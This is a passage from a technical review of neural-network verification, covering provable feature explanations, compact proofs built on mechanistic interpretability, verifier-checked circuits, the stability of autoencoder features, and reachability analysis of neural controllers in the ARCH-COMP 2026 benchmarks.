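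On large networks, the verifier also runs out of time on many pixels. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested this in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, using an image network with up to 230,000 ReLUs that earlier researchers had trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the deletion approach took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image. The verifier never found a counterexample, so every pixel in the explanation was there only because a query had timed out.

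When a query times out, their tool, FaVeX, instead marks the feature as unknown and leaves it free in later queries, so the search for counterexamples can vary more features. They demonstrate the difference on a small network for breast cancer data with nine features. The usual method frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for 6, times out on 7, frees 8 and times out on 9, so its explanation is {6, 7, 9}. FaVeX leaves feature 7 free after the timeout and then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. It reports 6, 8 and 9 as decisive and 7 as unknown.

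Fixing all four features still guarantees the decision, but "decisive" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The verifier never proved the network robust with feature 7 free, so feature 7 might change the decision even with 8 and 9 fixed. The usual method had proved that 8 was safe to free as long as 7 stayed fixed.

FaVeX also saves time by reusing results from earlier queries. Consecutive queries often differ by a single feature, so the verifier can start from the case splits it made for the previous query. The search for counterexamples starts from the most damaging input found so far and varies only the new feature. De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with the search strategies of VeriX and VeriX+, using the same verifier throughout. FaVeX was up to 13 times faster on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100.

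### Freeing many features at once

Checking features in parallel also saves time, but the results of separate checks can't simply be combined. In the loan example, the lender still approves the loan if only the savings or only the guarantor changes, but may refuse it if both change.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using CROWN's linear bounds. For each competing class, the bounds give the amount of lead the correct class can safely lose and the most that each feature can reduce that lead. A batch of features can vary together if, for every competing class, the sum of their maximum reductions is no more than the amount that can safely be lost.

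In one of the paper's examples, the budgets are 10 for rival 1 and 20 for rival 2. Feature 1 uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, feature 2 uses 7 and 4, and feature 3 uses 3 and 3. FAME takes features in order of the largest share they use of either budget, smallest first. It starts with feature 3, which uses at most 30%, and then takes feature 1, which uses at most 40%. Together they use 5 and 11. Adding feature 2 would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, above its budget of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

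CROWN's bounds are loose when every pixel can vary, and the budgets may be too small to free anything. FAME therefore assumes that only a limited number of pixels change at a time, and recomputes the bounds after each batch. A final run of VeriX+ can remove any pixels that the loose bounds failed to free.

The next table compares results on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. Each row gives an average per image.

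| Test by | Method | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | One pixel at a time, as in VeriX | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | Batches, as in VeriX+ | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 65 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | VeriX+ | 20 | 0.05 | 280 | 14 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | FAME, then VeriX+ | 20 | 0.05 | 224 | 14 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | FaVeX, undecided pixels fixed | up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 h |
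| De Palma and colleagues | FaVeX, undecided pixels free | up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 1.2 h |

The results from the two teams aren't directly comparable because the teams used differently trained networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also left out images that have empty explanations because the network was fully robust on them. The figures for the largest network come from only three images.

Boumazouza and colleagues claim that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+, but their results support this for only three of four networks. On the fourth, a fully connected network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 333 pixels and VeriX+'s averaged 313, though FAME took 9 seconds instead of 56. All four networks have only about 20 ReLUs, so these tests provide little evidence about large networks. The researchers also tried FAME on a small residual network from the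 verification competition.

### Explanations aimed at one mistake

An abductive explanation rules out a change to any other class, even though some mistakes are much worse than others. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the network's nearest alternative to a stop sign may be "no passing", but mistaking the sign for a speed limit of 60 would be far more dangerous. Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class and ranks the features by how strongly they affect that class's score. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of top-ranked features that can all change by up to ε without the named class scoring higher than the correct one.

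The result is a guarantee that even if these features change, the network won't mistake the stop sign for a speed limit of 60. This is almost the opposite of an abductive explanation, because the guarantee holds when the listed features vary, not when they stay fixed. It also doesn't cover the remaining classes.

Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX produced sets of 121 features for digits in 12 seconds and 31 features for traffic signs in 47 seconds. In their runs, VeriX produced sets of 472 features for digits in 700 seconds and 765 features for traffic signs in 1,536 seconds. The times show the benefit of binary search, but the two methods' set sizes measure different things. Wang and colleagues also held the listed features fixed and replaced the others with values from images of the named class. On traffic signs, the network avoided the named class in 70% of trials with the ViTaX sets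 and 93% with the VeriX sets, so the ViTaX sets cannot replace sufficient sets.

### Finding the smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm finds a set of features that is no longer sufficient if any one of them is removed, but a different sufficient set may be much smaller. Suppose a lender accepts either a bank guarantee or both a steady job and savings. For an applicant with all three, {job, savings} is minimal because neither feature is enough alone, but {guarantee} is sufficient with only one feature.

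For n features, the deletion algorithm needs n queries, each NP-hard in general. Finding the smallest sufficient set by brute force means checking up to 2^n sets. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class widely believed to be harder than NP. The problem combines a search for a set with a check that the decision stays the same for every change to the other features. Even if a verifier could do each check instantly, nobody knows how to avoid searching a huge number of sets in the worst case.

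For some simpler models the problem becomes much easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

where β is a constant and each fᵢ is a small network that reads only one feature. The total damage from changing several features is then just the sum of the separate damages.

Suppose f is 3, the decision is positive as long as f is at least 0, and freeing each of three features can lower f by at most 2.5, 1.4 and 1.4 respectively. Freeing the last two lowers f by at most 2.8, so fixing only the first guarantees the decision. A deletion algorithm that starts by freeing the first feature must fix the other two, because f could already have fallen to 0.5. The resulting explanation is minimal, but it contains two features when one would be enough.

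Bassan and colleagues therefore use a verifier to sort the features by how much varying each one can harm the prediction. This is relatively fast because the verifier only has to examine the small networks and can do so in parallel. Binary search then finds how many of the least harmful features can vary together, using only about log n queries to the full model. The resulting explanation is provably the smallest.

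The table compares their method with two versions of the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets. One version takes the features in alphabetical or numerical order, and the other starts with the features the output is least sensitive to. Each cell gives the average number of features and the average time.

| Data | Smallest explanation | Deletion, plain order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
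| Breast cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| FICO home loans | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new method is guaranteed to give the smallest explanations, but on the home-loan data it was slower than both alternatives. An explanation with four to six features is short enough to read. However, the method needs a less flexible model. An additive network can't represent a rule such as "approve if exactly one of x1 and x2 is true", because the effect of each feature depends on the other. For the same reason, additive networks are a poor fit for images.

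### Explanations too large to read

For the largest digit network that De Palma and colleagues tested, the average explanation covered 58% of the picture. They concede that the usual kind of explanation is too large to be meaningful for such networks, so they show the decisive and unknown pixels in different colours. In one example, the decisive pixels suggest how the digit could turn into another one. However, there are on average 207 decisive pixels per image, and they support the claim with example pictures, not with tests on users.

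A long explanation may be accurate, because the network may really depend on that many pixels. But when the method finds only minimal sets, a much shorter explanation may exist. The breast cancer explanations in the table above were about four times larger than necessary. For images, nobody can compute the smallest explanation, so the size of the excess is unknown.

### Many equally valid explanations

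A decision can have an enormous number of minimal explanations. Suppose a committee of 21 members votes unanimously and a simple majority is enough. Any 11 votes guarantee the result, so there are 352,716 abductive explanations, all of the same size. A program that reports only one of them makes 11 members look important and 10 irrelevant. If a sensitive feature appears in some explanations of a refused loan but not in others, the lender could also hide that feature's role by showing the applicant an explanation that omits it.

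One reply is to list all the explanations, which the hitting-set result makes possible. The program repeatedly proposes a set of features to fix. Of the explanations found so far, the set must share a feature with every contrastive one and must not contain all the features of any abductive one. If the verifier proves the set sufficient, the program shrinks it to a new abductive explanation. Otherwise, the program uses the verifier's counterexample to find a new contrastive explanation.

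In the loan example, the program might start by fixing nothing and find the contrastive explanation {1}. It then fixes feature 1, and the verifier finds that the decision changes if features 2 and 3 both change, which gives a second contrastive explanation, {2, 3}. The next two proposals, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, are both sufficient. No further proposal meets the conditions, so the list is complete.

A complete list of 352,716 explanations would be as hard to understand as the network. A user could instead check whether a feature appears in any explanation, or use the corrected Shapley scores from the previous section, which combine all the sufficient sets into one number per feature. Neither option is practical for image networks that need an hour or more per explanation.

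### The choice of ε

The abductive explanation at x is empty exactly when the network is robust at x, because then no feature needs to stay fixed. For the network with two ReLUs, the explanation of (1, 0) is empty when ε is below 0.75 and {x1} when ε is 0.75 or more. There is therefore less to explain about a more robust network at a given ε, and the user must choose a larger ε to learn anything. De Palma and colleagues used digit networks trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2, and explained them at ε = 0.25.

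A set that is sufficient at a large ε is also sufficient at a smaller one, though it may no longer be minimal. The number of abductive explanations can fall as ε grows. Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never does, but one of their own examples contradicts this. Their classifier's answer at (1, 1) differs from its answers at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If each feature can move by at most 0.5, both must move to change the answer, so fixing either one is sufficient and there are two explanations. If each can move by 1, either feature can change the answer alone, so both must stay fixed and there is only one explanation.

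Huang and Marques-Silva say that the choice of ε depends on how much robustness or coverage the user wants. That is reasonable for a sensor with a known error, but for a photograph no value of ε is obvious, and two people who choose different values may get different explanations of the same decision.

### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient set must guarantee the decision for every combination of the free features, including combinations that never occur. This makes explanations longer than they need to be. Suppose that every loan applicant with a steady job also has savings, because the lender accepts applications only from people who have paid into a company pension. Among real applicants, a steady job alone then guarantees approval, and {1} is a sufficient explanation. But the verifier also checks applicants with a steady job and no savings, so it requires {1, 2} or {1, 3}.

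In 2022, Niku Gorji and Sasha Rubin proposed that explanations should take such constraints into account, which can make the explanations shorter. This works well for tables because an analyst can write the constraints down. Nobody can define which pixel combinations are realistic, so for images a small ε is only a rough substitute.

### Accepting a high probability

A probabilistic explanation only requires the decision to stay the same with at least a given probability, such as 95%, when the free features take random values. In the original loan example, suppose savings and a guarantor are each present half the time, independently. Fixing only the job then leads to approval 75% of the time. A user who accepts 75% gets the one-feature explanation {1}, while one who demands 95% still needs two features.

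Requiring a prediction to hold only with a given probability can shorten explanations, but it removes a property on which the deletion algorithm depends. When the prediction must hold for every input, fixing an additional feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, but this can happen with probabilities. Take the rule "x1 or x2" and the input (1, 0), where the output is 1. If both features are random, the output is 1 in 75% of cases, but fixing x2 at 0 lowers this to 50%. A program can therefore remove features one at a time until no single removal is acceptable, and still miss a smaller set that would have worked. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that practical methods for computing such explanations exactly will ever scale to deep networks.

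Sampling gives a quick estimate but no proof. Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query in their method with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took about 5 seconds per explanation on the credit data and 7 on the home-loan data, compared with 133 and 318 seconds for the proven explanations. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of the sampled explanations as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data. On the credit data, the sampled explanations averaged 2.7 features, fewer than the 3.8 in the provably smallest ones, so at least some must have lacked a feature needed for the guarantee.

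## Proofs about what happens inside a network

A sufficient set of pixels shows which inputs determine a decision, but not what the network computes between the input and the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those steps from the weights, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled file. Some researchers use an explanation of the mechanism to shorten a formal proof, while others use a verifier to check the explanation.

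### Features, circuits and the usual tests

In this field, a feature is something the network computes internally that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "disease", rather than a single input number. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one identifiable computation. To test a circuit, researchers usually keep it intact, overwrite the values in the rest of the network and compare the output with the full network's. Ablation removes the other parts, often by setting their values to zero. Patching replaces those values with others, such as their averages over a data set or their values on another input. Researchers usually accept the circuit if the outputs stay close on a sample of inputs.

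The two-ReLU network from the section on verifiers, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose someone claims that only the first ReLU matters near (1, 0), and patches the second with 1, its value at that point. The circuit then computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1. At (1, 0), both the circuit and the network output 2, so the circuit passes the test. But at (1.6, −0.6), the network outputs 3.2 and the circuit outputs 2.

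More samples would quickly expose the error in two dimensions, but not necessarily in thousands. The test also used only one patch value, 1, while the second ReLU can output anything from 0 to 2.2 if each coordinate can move by 0.6. Passing the test doesn't show that every part of the circuit is necessary, either.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions, and no ReLU layer. The dimensions in the paper add up to 8,320 parameters per model. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a program can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Accuracy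 averaged 99.92% across the models.

The weights implement a simple mechanism in which the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21 and the others are much smaller, 21 gets a little over three quarters of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

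In each proof, a program computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any such model. The interpretation only guides the design of the program, so a wrong interpretation makes the bound loose but still valid. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The first shortcut works because attention takes an average. Roughly speaking, if the model is right on every list made from the maximum, the last number and one other value, it is also right on lists that mix several other values. For the list 5, 9, 30, 12, it is enough to check lists made from 30, 12 and 5, and those made from 30, 12 and 9. This shortcut and some reuse of intermediate results reduced the work by a factor of about four million, while the guaranteed accuracy fell only to 95.3%.

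Even shorter proofs avoid checking every triple. They group sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst one, because the model gives them little attention. They also bound parts of the network separately, which can lose information. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before computing the bounds. In the example, this gives the correct minimum of 0.

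| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check triples | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Check pairs, with averages moved | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Check pairs, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column estimates how many free parameters are still needed to describe the model if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. For the first row, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 lists. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer free parameters. This relation follows partly from how the measure is defined, since a program that considers fewer cases has fewer values to fill in.

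A separate comparison is more informative because it holds the proof strategy fixed. Among the 151 models, bounds tended to be tighter for those that more closely followed the simple pattern of giving larger numbers more attention. A more accurate interpretation therefore improved the guarantee without a longer proof.

### Noise without a pattern

The attention scores come from a table that is the product of four matrices. The strongest pattern in the table favours larger numbers and has a strength of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. The rest looks like noise and does little harm in practice, but a proof must still bound its effect.

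The quickest method is to simplify each of the four matrices before multiplying them. The limit on the error must then cover the case where the errors in all four combine in the worst possible way. That limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying the full matrices first avoids this problem but loses the time saved by simplifying them.

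Small errors that mostly cancel in practice could add up to a large one if they all went in the same direction, as with adversarial examples. To rule this out, a proof needs a reason why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short, understandable reason exists, and that errors will compound over several layers. They suggest settling for estimates that hold in typical cases, which may be useful but would lack the worst-case guarantee that distinguishes a proof from a test.

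### Proof as a test of an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any account of how a network works. A more accurate account should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a disagreement between two earlier teams. Both had studied networks that combine two permutations, such as two ways of reordering five objects, but they had described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked. Their program builds an idealised network from the new explanation and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then bounds how far the real network's scores differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than any reduction those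 differences could cause, the real network must also give the right answer.

For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful bound on its own. These results are good evidence for the new explanation in the networks where the bound is high. A low bound is harder to interpret, because either the explanation or the method of turning it into a proof could be at fault.

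The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no ReLU layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, addressed that gap with a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had described what went into and came out of its ReLU layer, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates the integral

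∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes something like one rectangle to the area under the curve.

The widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve give a bound on the error of such a sum. The program therefore doesn't have to try every pair of inputs, and its running time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Yip and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if the relative error is below 100%, which is a low standard. The speedup has no practical value yet, because there are only 3,481 pairs to try. The result matters because it shows that an explanation of a ReLU layer can replace some of the case-by-case checking.

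### Circuits found by a verifier

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reverses the approach and uses a verifier to find circuits in image networks. It proves up to three kinds of property.

Input robustness requires the circuit and the full network to give outputs within δ of each other for every input within ε of some chosen images. For classifiers, the main experiments compare only the score of the correct class. The toy circuit ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1 satisfies input robustness on the square around (1, 0) if δ is at least 1.2. Patching robustness keeps the chosen images fixed, but lets the parts outside the circuit take any combination of values that they reach on some input in a region. Minimality, which has several definitions, requires the circuit to contain no unnecessary parts.

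Hadad and colleagues join the original network to a copy that contains only the circuit, so that the verifier can compare the two. To prove input robustness, they give both the same input and bound the difference between their outputs. To prove patching robustness, they run the original on a second input and feed its internal values into the copy in place of the components the circuit leaves out.

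The search applies the deletion algorithm from the previous section to parts of the network instead of pixels, and α,β-CROWN checks each removal. One pass was enough for pixels, but here it may miss parts that can only be removed together. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x returns x. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, so the algorithm keeps all three, even though removing both ReLU terms together would leave the output unchanged.

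Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass does give a minimal circuit if two conditions hold. The circuit must work for every patch value from a region that includes all the inputs under study, and it must be possible to mix internal values from different inputs freely. The second condition is strict. In the network with two ReLUs, each can output 2.2 for some input in the square, but no input makes both output 2.2 at once. When adding parts can never break a valid circuit, the hitting-set method from the previous section can also find the smallest circuit, or at least a lower limit on its size.

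The next table shows the results for input robustness. The parts are neurons for the digit network and convolutional filters for the others. TaxiNet is a network for steering taxiing aircraft. Sizes and times are averages.

| Data | Parts in network | ε | Size found by sampling | Share of those proved robust | Size found by verifier | Verifier's search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
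| MNIST digits | 31 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verifier's circuits are all robust by construction, so the informative result is their size, which is only slightly larger. However, the sampling method checked each circuit only on the three unaltered images that defined the task. It would probably have done better if it had also attacked the candidate circuits with altered images. Each proof also covers only inputs close to three images, so the circuit doesn't explain how the network recognises a whole class.

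The circuits grow quickly as the region grows, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little, even if the proof is correct. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, the average proved circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons. In the separate test of patching robustness on CIFAR-10, it contained 65.6 of the 72 filters.

### Activation patterns and concepts

A specification can also use a network's internal values to define which inputs it covers. In 2023 Chuqin Geng and colleagues proposed doing this with neural activation patterns. For the digit 7, for example, a program records which ReLUs are on, and which are off, for nearly all training pictures of a 7. The specification then requires the network to answer "7" for every input with that pattern. Hadad and colleagues note that these inputs can extend beyond the small neighbourhoods used in local robustness. Researchers have since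 looked for patterns that involve as few neurons as possible.

In the two-ReLU network, the pattern "both on" covers every input where x1 ≥ |x2|. This region is unbounded, so it includes points far from any training example. But the pattern doesn't guarantee the positive class. At (0.1, 0), both ReLUs are on, but f is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. A verifier must therefore prove that a pattern implies the class, perhaps with additional limits on the input.

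The method assumes that a pattern found in training pictures captures what the class has in common. A new picture of a 7 may not match the pattern, and then the proof doesn't apply. Meaningless noise may also match it, and the specification then requires the network to classify that noise as a 7. These proofs can also be difficult. Marabou failed to solve most of the activation-pattern problems in the lookahead tests.

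Another proposal, by Ravi Mangal and colleagues in 2024, uses words to write specifications for an image classifier. It relies on CLIP, a separate model that turns both pictures and phrases into vectors. The concept "wheels" is strong in a picture if the picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "wheels". A fitted map translates the classifier's internal vectors into CLIP's, so an engineer can require, for example, that "wheels" be stronger than "ears" whenever the classifier labels a picture "truck".

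This lets a verifier handle properties that nobody can define in pixels, but it depends on two learned components. CLIP must represent "wheels" roughly as people understand the word, and the map must preserve that meaning. If CLIP associates wheels with roads, the verifier may prove a statement about roads. The cGAN benchmark has the same weakness because it also uses one network to evaluate another. A proof about a region of internal vectors, instead of actual pictures, also requires an argument that the region contains the vectors that relevant pictures produce.

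### Features that change with a synonym

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually read features from a second network trained to imitate part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal vector at some layer, while a transcoder reproduces the output of a nonlinear layer from that layer's input. Both are trained so that only a few units are active at once. Another language model can then label each unit from the texts that activate it, but the labels describe the original model only if the second network imitates it accurately.

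Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these features are in five open models with up to about two billion parameters. They measured how many of the 20 strongest features remained after a paraphrase. With the sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap equivalent to about 11 features, averaged over layers, and rewriting the whole sentence left fewer than five. Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with overlaps equivalent to about 17 features after a synonym and 14 after a full rewrite.

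If a paraphrase changes the features, that doesn't prove the imitation is wrong, because the model itself may respond differently to the paraphrase. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the difference between each part of the model and its imitation. In GPT-2's early layers, this error could be about as large as the changes that paraphrases caused in the model's own vectors. The error grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause.

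Training the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 on guaranteed bounds reduced the verified limit on its error by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features to 13.9, which should make them easier to read. Even so, the verifier could guarantee survival under a paraphrase for only two or three of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff reasonably attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

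The guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff ran sample paraphrases through the model and built a region around the resulting vectors at each layer. A paraphrase they didn't sample could produce a vector outside that region. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that every vector leaving one block falls within the region assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region is about five times too small for that. An accurate imitation could also lack a feature for some dangerous behaviour, and an auditor who relied on its labels would miss that behaviour.

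### Whether understanding can carry a proof

Understanding a network may be the way to make proofs about it scale, because the alternatives scale badly. Running every input becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows, and branch and bound may have to split on every unstable ReLU. A proof can avoid that work only if it uses structure in the network, which an interpretation is meant to describe. The drop from 2^47 operations to 2^25, with a bound still above 95%, shows that this can work. Hadad and colleagues' circuits don't provide comparable evidence, because they come from proofs that take minutes or hours and don't reduce the computation that later proofs need.

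These networks are far smaller than the models in use. Gross and colleagues' transformers had 8,320 parameters, and the largest network in the circuit experiments had about 273,000, going by its published layer sizes. Ladner and Althoff worked on much larger models, but only one layer at a time. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, roughly 1.5 million times as many as the largest network with proved circuits. The compact proofs also rely on tasks with a known right answer for every input, such as finding a maximum, and nobody has a formula for the right answer in most uses of a language model.

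Present features are too imprecise to support a proof about a whole language model. An interpretation can leave out 5% of what a layer does and still be useful to a researcher, but a proof has to account for the worst effect that the missing 5% could have, at every layer. More detailed interpretations may not solve this if much of the remainder is noise. Training the model itself to leave a smaller remainder looks more promising, since training on bounds already helped the GPT-2 autoencoder. But certified training has made image classifiers less accurate, and Ladner and Althoff retrained only the imitation, so the effect on a language model's abilities is unknown.

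## From a verified network to a safe system

A proof about a network's outputs or an internal circuit does not show that the machine the network controls is safe. Whether a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway depends on its speed and steering as well as on the network. The network's outputs steer the aircraft, which changes where the camera takes its next picture and therefore the network's next input. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, and the machine under control the plant.

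### One network in different machines

Suppose a camera network estimates an aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and a verifier has proved that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre. Left alone, the aircraft drifts outwards, so that p grows by 20% each second. The controller steers back by a fraction k of the estimate:

next p = 1.2p − k(p + e), with e between −1 and 1

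With k = 0.5, this becomes 0.7p − 0.5e. An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline is at most 4 metres off a second later, and it eventually settles within about 1.7 metres of it. With k = 0.1, the formula becomes 1.1p − 0.1e, and an aircraft that starts 1 metre off can be more than 10 metres off after 18 seconds, even though the proof about the network still holds.

A pendulum benchmark shows the same effect with a trained network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that must bring the pendulum's angle between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does if the network updates its command 20 times a second. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the network as reacting continuously and found a starting position from which the pendulum arrives too late. The requirement is also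 false in the version used in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), where the pendulum itself moves in steps of 0.05 seconds.

### Following the loop step by step

In a discrete-time model, x is the state of the plant, such as its position and speed, and u(x) is the network's command. One step is then

next x = x + δ × (F(x) + B·u(x) + w)

where δ is the length of the step, F describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes how strongly the command acts on it, and w is a disturbance such as wind. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every possible next state, using bound propagation for the network. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps.

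Each set is a little too large, and the next step starts from that set, so the excess can grow quickly. For example, suppose a plant has no drift and the controller is perfect, the next p is p − 0.5p, and p starts between −1 and 1. The true range halves at every step and is about ±0.001 after ten steps. A tool that uses plain intervals treats the two p's as unrelated, so its range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps.

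Linear bounds avoid this error, but the shape used to enclose the set of possible states also matters. If a square set turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. After eight such turns, the square is back where it began, but a tool that draws a new upright box at each step ends up with a box 16 times as wide. Zonotopes can tilt with the set, which reduces this overestimate.

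A tool can also join several steps into one large computation that keeps track of how the final state depends on the first. This gives tighter bounds, but the computation grows with every step. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use boxes by default and join steps only where the boxes fail to prove the requirement.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

An annual friendly competition compares tools for verifying closed-loop systems. For the 2026 round, published on 3 July, Sasaki and colleagues ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on the same server, with the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

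The table gives times in seconds for three of the tools. The last column shows CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026. They tested it on a desktop computer with discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, so its times aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Requirement false |
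| Cart with rotating weight, staying in bounds | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 79 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Undecided | 67 | 825 | Not tested |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | Not proved | 865 |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 106 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 227, smaller starting set | Undecided | No result | Not tested |
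| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided | Undecided |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | Violation, 6.8 | Violation, 6.1 | Violation, 1.9 | Requirement false |

A benchmark's number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 variables, in 33 seconds, though CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, which has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its unusual requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. There may be other causes, because CORA's computed set grew explosively even though its simulated runs looked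 stable. JuliaReach could prove the requirement, though, when it halved the range of starting speeds.

The cart-and-pole benchmark is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a ten-second run. CORA verified the benchmark only after shrinking each variable's starting range to 40%, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

On the navigation benchmark, CORA verified the controller trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single states. The names of controllers can be misleading. The "more robust" controller for the double pendulum violates its requirement, but that requirement is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller.

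In the remaining benchmark, nine networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the result depends on how the pilot responds. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the networks prevent a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations the advice allows, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. None of the tools reported a proof that covers every choice the pilot could make.

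Immrax settled six problems, all under its assumption of continuous reaction. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the competition report lists a violation in its table but a proof in its text. The returning tools settled almost the same problems as in 2025. The most notable change was in speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Splitting the plant as well as the network

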